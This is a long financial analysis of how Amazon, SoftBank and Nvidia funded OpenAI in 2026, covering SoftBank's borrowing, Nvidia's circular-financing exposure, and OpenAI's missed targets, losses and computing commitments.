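Amazon reported on 31 July that it had completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI. It invested $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives the same figures from the same quarterly filing and adds that both payments bought Series C preferred stock. At $687.69 a share, the two payments come to about 19.9 million and 31.0 million shares.

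The Financial Times' sources said the final payment arrived in the last week of July and took Amazon's stake to about 5%. Based on the share counts implied by the round, the stake would be 5.9%. The sources may have rounded down. If they rounded to the nearest percent, OpenAI had at least 1.32 billion shares by then, some 80 million more than the round implies. Amazon declined to comment on the size of its stake.

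The filing figures don't show whether Amazon had to pay. The Information noted that Amazon gave no reason for making the investment, and that OpenAI had not gone public.

A listing does not appear to have triggered Amazon's payments, because that condition required a public S-1 and in July OpenAI was still expected to list the following year. A milestone is harder to rule out because the milestones are not public, but according to both summaries of the Financial Times story, Amazon paid before OpenAI had met the conditions. The timing of the payments also suggests that no milestone triggered them. A milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, within days of OpenAI's notice. Amazon bought 39% of them in one quarter and the rest in the next, which the letter allowed it to do by choice.

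That is good evidence but not proof. The letter also provides for a partial purchase if the law at first permits Amazon to buy only some of the shares, so a missing regulatory approval could have split an obligatory payment in two. A few blacked-out words at the end of the milestone clause might also allow instalments, and the two companies could change any term by written agreement.

There is some sign that they reached a new understanding. In April, OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft so that AWS and other cloud companies could serve it too. Amazon then agreed to invest the full $50 billion, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as reported by 聯合新聞網. Microsoft had earlier thought that the Amazon deal might breach its own contract and had considered going to court. A legal threat like that would fit what little is public about the "Specified Event", which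 had to be something that OpenAI's senior managers could become aware of and that could later end, though many other events would fit too.

Amazon therefore most likely chose to pay once the Microsoft problem was resolved. That is a slightly odd choice for a purely financial investor. Amazon had already locked in the February price, and its protection against cheaper share sales, until the end of 2028. Keeping the $35 billion for another nine months would have earned about $1 billion at 4% interest and preserved a limited chance that the obligation would lapse.

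Amazon had reasons to be relaxed about the cost. By the end of March, its books valued the $8 billion it had invested in Anthropic since 2023 at $74.2 billion. As OpenAI's supplier, Amazon also stood to gain commercially from OpenAI having cash in 2026, whatever OpenAI's shares were worth.

Amazon expects a customary lock-up after OpenAI lists, according to 金融界. During a lock-up, which often lasts around six months, existing shareholders may not sell their shares.

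### Which of April's doubts the payments answer

When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI had no unconditional claim to $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion. Bloomberg described that $35 billion as contingent at the time, and The Decoder had already pointed out that only $15 billion was secure.

Amazon paid the $35 billion within five months of signing, even though OpenAI's listing slipped into 2027. The fear behind those remarks had been that the money would never come, or would come only if OpenAI listed. The payment mattered to OpenAI because it was slightly more than the company's total costs for 2025. It also removed the largest doubt about the arithmetic behind the $852 billion valuation, since by August only SoftBank and Nvidia still had instalments to pay.

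The full payment also ended the commitment, so whether AGI was ever one of the milestones no longer affects OpenAI's funding. If it was, the contract's definition would still be interesting, because it would show what two of the companies closest to the technology would accept as a test for AGI when $35 billion depended on it.

By the end of July, Amazon had invested all $50 billion, while most of the $138 billion that OpenAI had promised to spend at AWS had not yet been spent. Amazon's payment does not resolve the complaint about circular financing, which was never about whether Amazon would pay.

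## SoftBank's borrowed money and Nvidia's chip sales

After Amazon's last payment in July, SoftBank still owed OpenAI $10 billion, and so did Nvidia if it had paid on schedule. Amazon could pay from cash, but SoftBank had to borrow its entire $30 billion. Some of Nvidia's money was likely to come back to it as sales, because OpenAI needs enormous quantities of its chips.

### A bridge loan and three payments

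SoftBank's three $10 billion tranches were due on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, though an OpenAI listing could have brought the later dates forward. SoftBank Group planned to fund them at first with bridge loans and other bank financing.

SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes the main loan, a $40 billion facility from JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks, maturing on 25 March 2027. The loan was unsecured, so the banks had no claim on any particular asset if SoftBank failed to repay.

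SoftBank borrowed $10 billion under this facility on the day it paid the first tranche, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It did the same for the second tranche in July, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). By September it had drawn a total of $30 billion, $10 billion more than the two tranches had cost. The terms allowed this because the loan was also for general corporate purposes.

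SoftBank then repaid the loan six months early. It announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would pay off the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September. It also cancelled the undrawn $10 billion of the facility. On 1 October, SoftBank completed the third tranche of its investment, which brought its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion and its stake to 13%, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*.

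OpenAI received all of SoftBank's money on time, but SoftBank had mostly replaced one kind of debt with another. SoftBank did not name a source for the $25.9 billion in its repayment notice. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) does list what the company raised between July and September, a record $56.5 billion.

| What SoftBank raised, July to September 2026 | Amount |
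|---|---|
| Two-year senior term loan | $11.9 billion |
| Foreign-currency bonds | $11.1 billion |
| Loan linked to the value of OpenAI's shares | $10.0 billion |
| Cash now for a later settlement in Intel shares or their value | $7.4 billion |
| Domestic bonds | $6.9 billion |
| Extra borrowing against shares in the chip designer Arm | $5.0 billion |
| Borrowing against assets of SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | $4.2 billion |

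SoftBank agreed the term loan with around 20 banks just a week before the repayment, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). That loan covered less than half of the $25.9 billion, so the rest must have come from other items in the table or from cash SoftBank already held. The third tranche is easier to trace. Observer reports that SoftBank paid it from the foreign-currency bonds, which CNA calls the largest high-yield corporate bond sale in the world. (High-yield bonds pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrower riskier.)

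SoftBank's interest-bearing debt rose by 7.91 trillion yen (about $50 billion) in the six months to September, according to *SoftBank Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German analysis of its results. Not all of that went to OpenAI, as SoftBank was also paying for power plants and data centres in the United States.

### Lenders wanted more than OpenAI shares

SoftBank had hoped to raise some of the money by borrowing against its OpenAI shares, and in April it sought a $10 billion margin loan secured by them. The banks discussed an interest rate of about 7.9%, according to The Paypers' *SoftBank seeks USD 10 bln OpenAI-backed loan* (2026). At that rate, the loan would have cost nearly $800 million a year in interest.

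The talks stalled, and SoftBank reportedly had to cut the loan to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value a private company, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* that SoftBank tried again in July for the full $10 billion and offered its own guarantee. The offer worked, and in August SoftBank signed a two-year loan with five arrangers, including Goldman Sachs and the US investment firm Apollo, according to Mint's *SoftBank secures $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI stake*.

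Accounts differ on what secures this loan. Mint says the OpenAI stake backs it. Observer, in a more detailed report three months later, says SoftBank pledged no OpenAI shares and the lenders instead have cash collateral and the guarantee. Both say a sharp fall in the value of OpenAI's preferred shares can force SoftBank to post cash or repay early.

If Observer is right, the lenders used OpenAI's share price as a warning sign but relied on SoftBank for repayment. By contrast, lenders extended SoftBank's loan against its Arm shares to $25 billion with no claim on SoftBank itself, because Arm is publicly traded and they can sell the shares. SoftBank's OpenAI stake was worth about $100 billion on paper but could not support a $10 billion loan on its own. This means that the banks would not count on selling OpenAI shares at the $852 billion valuation, though it doesn't prove that the valuation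 was too high.

### The rating agencies' view

S&P Global, which rates borrowers' ability to repay, lowered its outlook for SoftBank from stable to negative in March, days after the OpenAI deal. It kept SoftBank's rating at BB+, one step below investment grade. NDTV Profit's *SoftBank's $30 Billion OpenAI Bet Spurs S&P Credit Outlook Cut* reports that S&P lowered the outlook because it considered OpenAI one of SoftBank's investments with "the weakest credit quality" and expected unlisted shares to grow from an estimated 42% of the portfolio to more than half. A company in trouble may need months to find a buyer for unlisted shares, while listed ones can be sold within days.

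S&P restored SoftBank's stable outlook in July because Arm's share price had risen, which made SoftBank's debt smaller relative to its assets. OpenAI was not a factor. In August, S&P's Makiko Yoshimura still called OpenAI's credit profile "very weak", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* (2026). Fitch, another rating agency, named a correction in the AI market as a major credit risk.

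SoftBank and S&P both track SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio, which is its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. At the end of March, the ratio was 17% by SoftBank's calculation and 33% by S&P's. S&P's figure was higher because it counts loans secured on shares in companies such as Arm, while SoftBank leaves them out. SoftBank's policy is to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency.

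SoftBank's own figure was 15.9% by 30 September. If its debt stayed the same, the value of its holdings on that measure could fall by 36% before the ratio reached 25%. But Arm and OpenAI make up most of the portfolio, and a slump in AI would probably hit both. SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, said in Tokyo in November that he had passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic because SoftBank was already putting money into OpenAI.

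### Thirteen per cent of a private company

At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, SoftBank's 13% stake is worth about $111 billion. A 10% change in that valuation would change the stake's value by about $11 billion, which is more than any one of SoftBank's three investment tranches.

SoftBank paid $64.6 billion for its 13% stake in OpenAI, so it loses money if OpenAI is worth less than about $497 billion, 42% below the March valuation. Amir Anvarzadeh of Asymmetric Advisors, a research firm, told Reuters in August that OpenAI's true value was perhaps no more than $300 billion. He based this on the smaller listing plans of Chinese AI companies, which is a rough comparison because those companies also have much smaller businesses. At $300 billion, SoftBank's stake would be worth $39 billion, $26 billion less than it paid.

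The date of OpenAI's listing matters to SoftBank because, if OpenAI's value falls, SoftBank can wait for a recovery only as long as its lenders allow. SoftBank owes interest whether or not OpenAI lists, and OpenAI is losing money and pays no dividends to cover it. SoftBank's group-wide financing costs were 461.9 billion yen, about $2.9 billion, in the three months to September.

The bridge loan would have matured on 25 March 2027. OpenAI is now expected to list in the first half of 2027, so SoftBank could not have counted on selling OpenAI shares to repay the loan. It might have come due before the shares were listed, and would certainly have come due before the end of a customary six-month lock-up.

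The new debts give SoftBank more time. The $11.9 billion term loan and the $10 billion OpenAI-linked loan both run for two years, and the Arm facility now matures in September 2028. Up to $46.9 billion falls due around August and September 2028. If OpenAI lists by the end of June 2027, the lock-up would end around the end of that year, and SoftBank could start selling shares about eight months before the debts are due. If OpenAI listed a year later, the lock-up would end after the debts were due, and SoftBank would have to refinance again or sell other assets.

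A listing would help SoftBank even if it never sold a share, because lenders would have a daily price for the collateral, as they do with Arm. S&P said in March that it would consider a better outlook if listings of companies such as OpenAI made SoftBank's portfolio easier to sell. ETV Bharat's *SoftBank Reports $7.1 Billion Quarterly Loss As AI Investment Concerns Weigh* (2026) quotes Nico Rosti, an independent researcher, who described the OpenAI stake as "an asset that cannot be sold at a screen price". In the meantime, investors are charging for the uncertainty. Insuring $100 million of SoftBank's debt against default cost about $3.6 million a year in April, and by early November the cost had reached its highest level in four years.

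### Nvidia's smaller investment

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in ten instalments of $10 billion. In return, OpenAI planned to install up to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity and buy millions of Nvidia's processors. The companies never turned the letter into a contract. Business Standard's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes Nvidia's $30 billion investment as a replacement for that plan.

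The new deal ties Nvidia's investment less closely to its equipment sales. Under the old one, Nvidia's payments would have followed OpenAI's purchases of Nvidia equipment, so the investment would have worked rather like a rebate. Nvidia's 2026 instalments fell due on fixed dates, and it bought its shares at the same price as T. Rowe Price.

In the February announcement, OpenAI also said it would use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference (running finished models for users) and 2 gigawatts for training new models on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The total is half the capacity in the 2025 plan, while Nvidia's investment is 30% of the amount in that plan.

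Nvidia probably paid all three instalments, but its accounts don't separate OpenAI from its other investments. In the quarter to 26 April it spent $18.6 billion in cash on stakes in private companies and had another $27 billion of investment commitments outstanding, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Nvidia (2026) reported adding $13.1 billion to its private stakes in the next quarter. From August to October it invested $16 billion in public and private companies, according to UA.News' *Value of Nvidia's stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion*. Each quarter's total is large enough to include a $10 billion instalment, and the commitments outstanding in April were large enough to include the other two. No report of a missed payment has emerged.

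In August Nvidia took on much more exposure to OpenAI than it had through its shares. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing a data centre campus in Ohio, and OpenAI is to lease buildings there for 20 years. Nvidia guaranteed the leases on nine of the buildings, with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. With some exceptions, those nine will contain only Nvidia's equipment. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia may have to pay instead, up to $105 billion.

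ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that each guarantee starts only when its building is ready for use, and that the first will start in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure rises as more buildings open and then falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia said in November that it had not yet paid anything under its guarantees. Even so, its maximum exposure is three and a half times its equity investment, and the guarantees offer none of the profit that shares would bring if OpenAI did well.

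### Following one dollar

Suppose Nvidia buys $1 of new OpenAI shares, and OpenAI uses the dollar to rent computers from a cloud provider. The provider spends an assumed 60 cents on Nvidia chips and the rest on buildings, electricity, staff, interest and its own profit. In the quarter to April, Nvidia had about 75% of its revenue left after the cost of the products it sold. At that rate, it makes 45 cents of gross profit on the chips.

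Nvidia now reports 60 cents of revenue and 45 cents of gross profit, but it has 55 cents less cash. It paid $1 for OpenAI shares and 15 cents to make the chips, and received 60 cents for the chips. The $1 does not count as a cost because Nvidia received shares that it values at $1.

If OpenAI thrives, Nvidia has bought a dollar's worth of shares for 55 cents. If the shares become worthless, Nvidia has lost 55 cents overall, but it records the chip revenue first and the loss later, on a different line of its accounts. An investor who looked only at revenue growth would have seen the chip sales but not the loss.

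The example also shows why Nvidia can't profit just by funding purchases of its own chips. It loses cash each time the money circulates, so others must eventually put money in. OpenAI's customers already supply some of that money.

In practice, the loop is riskier because the cloud provider buys the chips before OpenAI has paid for them. Suppose OpenAI spends Nvidia's $1 on the first year's rent of a five-year, $5 contract. If chips again account for 60% of the total, the provider borrows to buy $3 of chips at the start. Nvidia's $1 investment has then helped produce $3 of Nvidia's revenue in one year, and the provider is relying on OpenAI to find the remaining $4 of rent.

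Oracle, the US software and cloud company, is in roughly this position. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted business, according to The Decoder. S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB-, one notch above SoftBank's, and called OpenAI a "key credit risk". If OpenAI failed, Oracle could be left with huge data centres it couldn't fill. Microsoft and Amazon would also suffer, but S&P noted that they had more money and more uses of their own for spare computers.

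AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, gave OpenAI warrants rather than cash as part of a deal to supply up to 6 gigawatts of capacity. The warrants cover 160 million AMD shares, worth more than $26 billion in February.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue comes from OpenAI

Published figures on Nvidia's customers don't show OpenAI separately. OpenAI runs Nvidia systems in data centres that belong to Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, so its demand largely reaches Nvidia as orders from other companies. At the end of July, five direct customers accounted for 22%, 14%, 13%, 11% and 10% of the money customers owed Nvidia. Nvidia did not name them in that disclosure, and some may be manufacturers that assemble servers for several cloud companies.

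Nvidia's first two instalments to OpenAI totalled $20 billion. Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in the quarter to April and $96.2 billion in the next, a total of $177.8 billion. Even if OpenAI had immediately spent all $20 billion on Nvidia chips, that would have accounted for 11% of Nvidia's revenue in those six months.

That is large enough to matter, but too small to support the simplest form of the complaint, that Nvidia is just buying its own products. The ceiling excludes the chips that cloud providers bought with borrowed money because they had OpenAI contracts, as well as the other AI companies Nvidia has backed. Nvidia spent a total of $58 billion on equity investments in the nine months to October.

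### Profits from a higher price

SoftBank revalues its OpenAI stake every quarter and includes the change in its reported profit. In the year to March 2026, it reported $42.1 billion of gains on OpenAI, out of about $46 billion for its Vision Fund business, according to Quartz (2026). At the end of that year, SoftBank valued the stake at $79.6 billion. The stake had cost $34.6 billion, and SoftBank had received no cash from the $45 billion gain.

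SoftBank's gain has not grown since then. On 30 September it valued its OpenAI shares at $99.6 billion, against a cost of $54.6 billion. Both figures had risen by the $20 billion that SoftBank paid in April and July, so the gain was still $45 billion.

Without another rise in OpenAI's valuation, SoftBank reported a loss of 1.12 trillion yen, about $7 billion, for July to September. Analysts had expected a profit of 129 billion yen. The causes of the loss included a $3.7 billion charge after SoftBank changed its plans to buy power equipment. OpenAI did not add to the loss, because SoftBank had left OpenAI's valuation unchanged.

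Part of SoftBank's capacity to buy OpenAI shares in 2026 came from the rise in the price of the OpenAI shares it already owned. Under a 25% ceiling on its loan-to-value ratio, a $45 billion paper gain on its holdings allows SoftBank to borrow about $11 billion more, enough to buy another tranche of OpenAI shares. This is not improper, and SoftBank has stayed well below the ceiling.

Nvidia uses a more cautious method for most of its private stakes. It records them at cost and changes the value when it observes a new price in a comparable transaction or concludes that an investment has lost value. In the six months to July, it still reported $7.5 billion of unrealised gains on private companies, and its gains on all shares, public and private, were $23.7 billion. In the quarter to April, gains on shares made up almost a quarter of its pre-tax profit, but most of them came from listed companies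 and so did not depend on OpenAI's valuation.

A lower-priced round would put all this into reverse. Suppose OpenAI sold comparable new shares for $550 each, 20% below the $687.69 of March. SoftBank would record a loss of about $22 billion, half of its accumulated gain and three times its loss for July to September. Nvidia would probably write down its $30 billion investment by about $6 billion. (Any adjustment to the Series C conversion price would soften both losses a little.)

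Nvidia could easily absorb that loss, since it made $53.5 billion of operating income in one quarter. SoftBank could quickly face a demand for cash, because the fall might trigger the clause in its OpenAI-linked loan that lets lenders call for it. SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio would also rise just as it needed to borrow. How far OpenAI's shares must fall to trigger the clause isn't public.

### Is the demand real?

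Critics of these arrangements mostly accept that OpenAI has real customers, but they worry that suppliers' money makes demand look larger and safer than it is. They also worry that the same companies would be hurt in several ways if OpenAI faltered. Nvidia would lose chip sales, write down its OpenAI shares and perhaps have to pay rent on buildings in Ohio. It has also promised its own suppliers $390 billion for memory and other components, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, because it expects demand to last. In *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27*, the industry analyst Jon Peddie describes Nvidia as shifting from a technology company to a finance company.

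Nvidia's defenders can point out that suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend people the price of a car, and those sales are still real. The practice goes wrong when the customer can't earn enough to repay. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment lent heavily to new network operators and had to write off many of the loans when those operators went bankrupt. The risk in Nvidia's case therefore depends on whether OpenAI and its cloud providers can earn enough from users.

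Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in February that "in this new world of AI, compute is revenues," according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's record gives this some support, since its computing capacity and revenue had each roughly tripled every year, according to the Financial Times. But revenue can triple while a company loses money on every sale, and OpenAI's costs in 2025 were still far higher than its revenue.

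On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Nvidia made the broader case that its largest cloud customers were reporting faster revenue growth and wider profit margins, and that the cloud industry had more than $2 trillion of orders on its books. The customers' results are good evidence that demand is independent of OpenAI, because companies like Microsoft and Amazon have millions of other customers. The orders are weaker evidence, because OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon total about $700 billion at their reported sizes. If the $2 trillion includes all of those contracts, they could make up as much as a third of it.

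A better test is how much Nvidia's customers owe it relative to what they buy. That ratio usually rises when a supplier props up its sales with easy credit. At Nvidia it fell from about 51 days of sales in January to 45 by the end of April. Customers were therefore paying promptly, although Nvidia later disclosed that it gives some investment-grade customers up to a year to pay when they build large data centres. The test would not detect customers who pay on time with money that Nvidia or its fellow investors gave them.

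OpenAI's public S-1 should fill much of that gap by showing how much cash comes in from customers, how much goes to suppliers that are also shareholders, and whether the difference is shrinking. The critics would have been largely right if OpenAI needed new investment just to pay the rent on computers it already used, but their case would be much weaker if customers' payments covered the cost of running the models and investors paid only for new ones.

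A cut in Nvidia's investments may also show how much demand for its chips depends on its own funding. Its last scheduled instalment was due in October, and investors who spoke to TechCrunch expect the company to become more selective. Colette Kress, a senior Nvidia executive, said in November that it would keep supporting strong customers but would examine new investments and guarantees carefully as other sources of capital appeared. If Nvidia invests less in 2027 and the companies it has backed keep buying its chips with money from their own customers, the demand did not depend on Nvidia's funding. A fall in orders soon after the funding stopped would be strong evidence that it did.

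## The missed targets, the losses and the computing bill

OpenAI can keep paying its suppliers only if its revenue grows about as fast as its orders for computers. On 27 April 2026, less than four weeks after the round closed, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's leaders doubted revenue would grow that fast.

### What the Journal reported

The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Its story came down to four claims:

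- ChatGPT missed an internal target of one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025.
- OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026, after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and business sales.
- Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told other leaders she was worried that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough.
- Directors had examined data-centre deals more closely and questioned the efforts of Sam Altman, the chief executive, to secure even more computing power.

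The claims about Friar and the directors come from the story's opening paragraphs, which appear in Climateer Investing's blog post *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarises the misses and adds that ChatGPT was struggling to keep subscribers.

The missed user target was already known. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, The Information had reported in February that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, short of the billion OpenAI wanted. The missed revenue targets were new but are easy to overstate. City AM's *OpenAI fails to hit growth targets ahead of IPO* adds that OpenAI missed its annual revenue target. That seems to conflict with The Decoder's figures, which put 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, $100 million above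 OpenAI's forecast. City AM may mean a narrower target, perhaps one for ChatGPT alone.

OpenAI responded scornfully. "This is ridiculous," Altman and Friar told Reuters in a joint statement carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. They said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". The company called the story "prime clickbait" and said its business was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Its spokesman Steve Sharpe said the enterprise business was "in the best place it has ever been".

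None of this contradicts a specific claim in the story. OpenAI did not say ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by December or that revenue had met the monthly targets, and Friar did not deny raising the worry. The joint statement denies a rift, but two executives who agree to buy as much computing as the company can afford can still disagree about how much that is.

OpenAI gave a better answer on social media, where its press account agreed with Rittenhouse Research's complaint that the Journal had ignored GPT-5.5, a new model, and an update to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The account put "breakout Codex growth" first among the "real leading indicators", according to *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026). Analysts at the broker Wedbush also rejected the idea that growth was weakening. The argument was reasonable because the missed targets were for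 the months before the new products came out, although it turned out to be wrong for the spring and right for the summer.

### Growing fast and still missing targets

When the round closed, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and that the company was generating $2 billion of revenue a month. Later accounts support the revenue figure. Revenue was $5.7 billion from January to March, or $1.9 billion a month, about three times what it had been a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

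A company can triple its revenue and still miss its targets. Suppose Larkspur, the bicycle-lamp firm, sells 1,000 lamps in January and plans to sell 1,500 in February. If it sells 1,300, its sales have risen by 30% but are 13% below target. The miss does real harm only if Larkspur has already ordered the glass for 1,500 lamps.

Altman committed OpenAI to roughly $600 billion of future data-centre spending in deals made in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. The same article gives a revenue target of $30 billion for 2026. The $2 billion a month that OpenAI announced in March was a rate of $24 billion a year, a fifth short of that target. After the first quarter, OpenAI needed to average $2.7 billion a month for the rest of the year. That was possible at the rate the company was growing, but it left little room for slow growth in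 the spring.

The monthly targets themselves are not public, so nobody outside can tell whether OpenAI missed them by 2% or 20%.

The number of users had also barely changed. Altman had told staff early in the year that ChatGPT was growing by 10% a month again, which would have taken it from 910 million weekly users to a billion in about a month. The average for the first quarter was 905 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. An average can hide growth within the quarter, but at the end of March OpenAI still claimed only "more than 900 million", and it would probably have given a higher figure if it had reached 990 million.

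### The accounts from January to September

OpenAI shares its results with investors every quarter, and journalists obtained the figures for the first three quarters of 2026.

| | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating loss, including stock awards | $9.3 billion | $12.3 billion | about $13.5 billion |
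| Adjusted operating loss | about $7.0 billion | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue | $1.22 | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The second-quarter revenue and full operating loss come from Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen*. The adjusted figures for the second and third quarters come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, a Journal story about an investor presentation. The $13.5 billion is a Financial Times figure, which the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) repeats.

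People therefore cite two figures for last summer's loss. The adjusted loss of $10.9 billion excludes some large items, mainly stock awards to staff, and the $13.5 billion figure includes them. Stock awards use no cash, but they dilute other shareholders.

The second quarter justified the April worries. Jin and Driebusch report in *OpenAI’s second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic* that revenue grew by 18%, which disappointed shareholders who had hoped OpenAI would catch up with Anthropic. After OpenAI released new models in July, revenue grew by about half in one quarter.

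OpenAI's operating loss, including stock awards, reached about $35 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $20.9 billion in all of 2025. The loss per dollar of revenue rose from $1.60 in 2025 to $1.84 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.35 in the third.

In the first quarter, OpenAI spent $3.5 billion on serving customers, mostly for running models. That left $2.2 billion of its $5.7 billion in revenue, a gross margin of 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. But research and development, which includes training new models, cost $8.6 billion, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

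Customers therefore paid more than the reported cost of running the models, which weakens the complaint about circular financing. A major caveat is that most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and it is unclear how much of the cost of serving them is included in the $3.5 billion.

The accounts also give some support to Altman's wish to order computers early. OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%, partly because demand exceeded expectations and the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. Ordering too little computing reduces OpenAI's margin and may drive away customers, but ordering too much means paying for idle machines with money raised from investors, which was reportedly Friar's worry.

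### Why $600 billion and $1.4 trillion both circulate

At least five totals for OpenAI's computing bill have appeared since late 2025. They cover different years, and some are contracts while others are plans.

| Total | When reported | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | Announced deals over eight years |
| About $600 billion | February 2026 | Planned spending up to 2030 |
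| $665 billion | June 2026 | Commitments to cloud providers at the end of 2025, running to 2030 |
| $856 billion | September 2026 | Planned spending on computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| About $750 billion | December 2026 | Commitments up to the end of the decade |

The $600 billion figure came from an unnamed person who described what OpenAI was telling investors, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030* (2026). Many outlets treated it as a cut from $1.4 trillion, but part of the difference is that the $600 billion covers a shorter period. Spread evenly over eight years, the $1.4 trillion comes to $875 billion for the five years from 2026 to 2030, which is still $275 billion more than the new figure. Some of that gap may be spending due late in the eight years, and some was probably never firmly committed. For example, Nvidia's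 2025 letter of intent envisaged at least 10 gigawatts of capacity, and the 2026 deal covers 5.

By July, OpenAI had raised the lower figure for its planned spending to $856 billion by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, which cites the Financial Times. That is almost exactly five years' share of the earlier $1.4 trillion plan.

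OpenAI's contracts matter more than its plans in judging whether it can pay. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Revenue Growth Reportedly Slows As Anthropic Pulls Ahead* lists contracts worth more than $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with AWS and $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. Amazon's February expansion adds $100 billion, bringing the total to just over $710 billion, though some of that falls due after 2030. The $750 billion in the table, from a December Journal story in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), is close to that total, which suggests that it consists mainly of these contracts. If so, OpenAI has already contracted for nearly 90% of the computing it plans to buy by 2030.

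Most of the $665 billion did not appear on OpenAI's balance sheet at the end of 2025. Under normal accounting, a company that agrees to rent computers in 2029 generally records no debt until the computers are available to it. A reader who looked only at OpenAI's recorded debts would therefore have missed by far its largest obligation.

How firm are the contracts? Wallstreetcn's article takes the hard view that OpenAI must pay whether or not demand for AI grows as it expects. The contracts are not public, and there are reasons to think they are a little softer than that:

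- A supplier has to deliver before it can charge, so a late data centre delays OpenAI's payments.
- Some contracts have conditions, such as the clause about chip performance in the Amazon deal.
- OpenAI had set aside almost $100 billion for backup capacity to meet unforeseen demand, as Fortune reported in 2025, and it could presumably cut this first.
- Oracle depends on OpenAI for about half of its contracted business and would lose a great deal by forcing its customer into bankruptcy.

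OpenAI could also train fewer models. Its February forecast of computing spending by 2030 includes nearly $440 billion for training. But training less saves money only if OpenAI can hand back the capacity or rent it to someone else. A slump that hurt OpenAI would probably leave other companies with spare computers too.

### How long the money looked likely to last in April

In April, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion of cash in 2026 on revenue of $30 billion. If all that revenue arrived as cash, the company would spend about $55 billion during the year. Even if all of that went on computing, it would cover only 9% of the $600 billion, leaving $545 billion for the following four years, an average of $136 billion a year.

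This is why Friar's worry, as the Journal described it, was about future contracts. OpenAI was in no danger of running out of cash in 2026. It had $40 billion of cash and securities at the end of 2025 and more than $73 billion three months later.

The increase closely fits the round's payment schedule. By 31 March OpenAI should have received $15 billion from Amazon, about $12 billion from the smaller investors and, if Nvidia paid before the quarter ended, another $10 billion. Adding that $37 billion to the $40 billion and subtracting the $3.7 billion of cash OpenAI burned during the quarter gives $73.3 billion. This total excludes SoftBank's first payment, which arrived on 1 April.

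OpenAI's February forecasts give its expected cash burn for each later year, which is enough to calculate when its money would have run out under three assumptions. Each calculation starts from the $40 billion OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and ignores any new fundraising.

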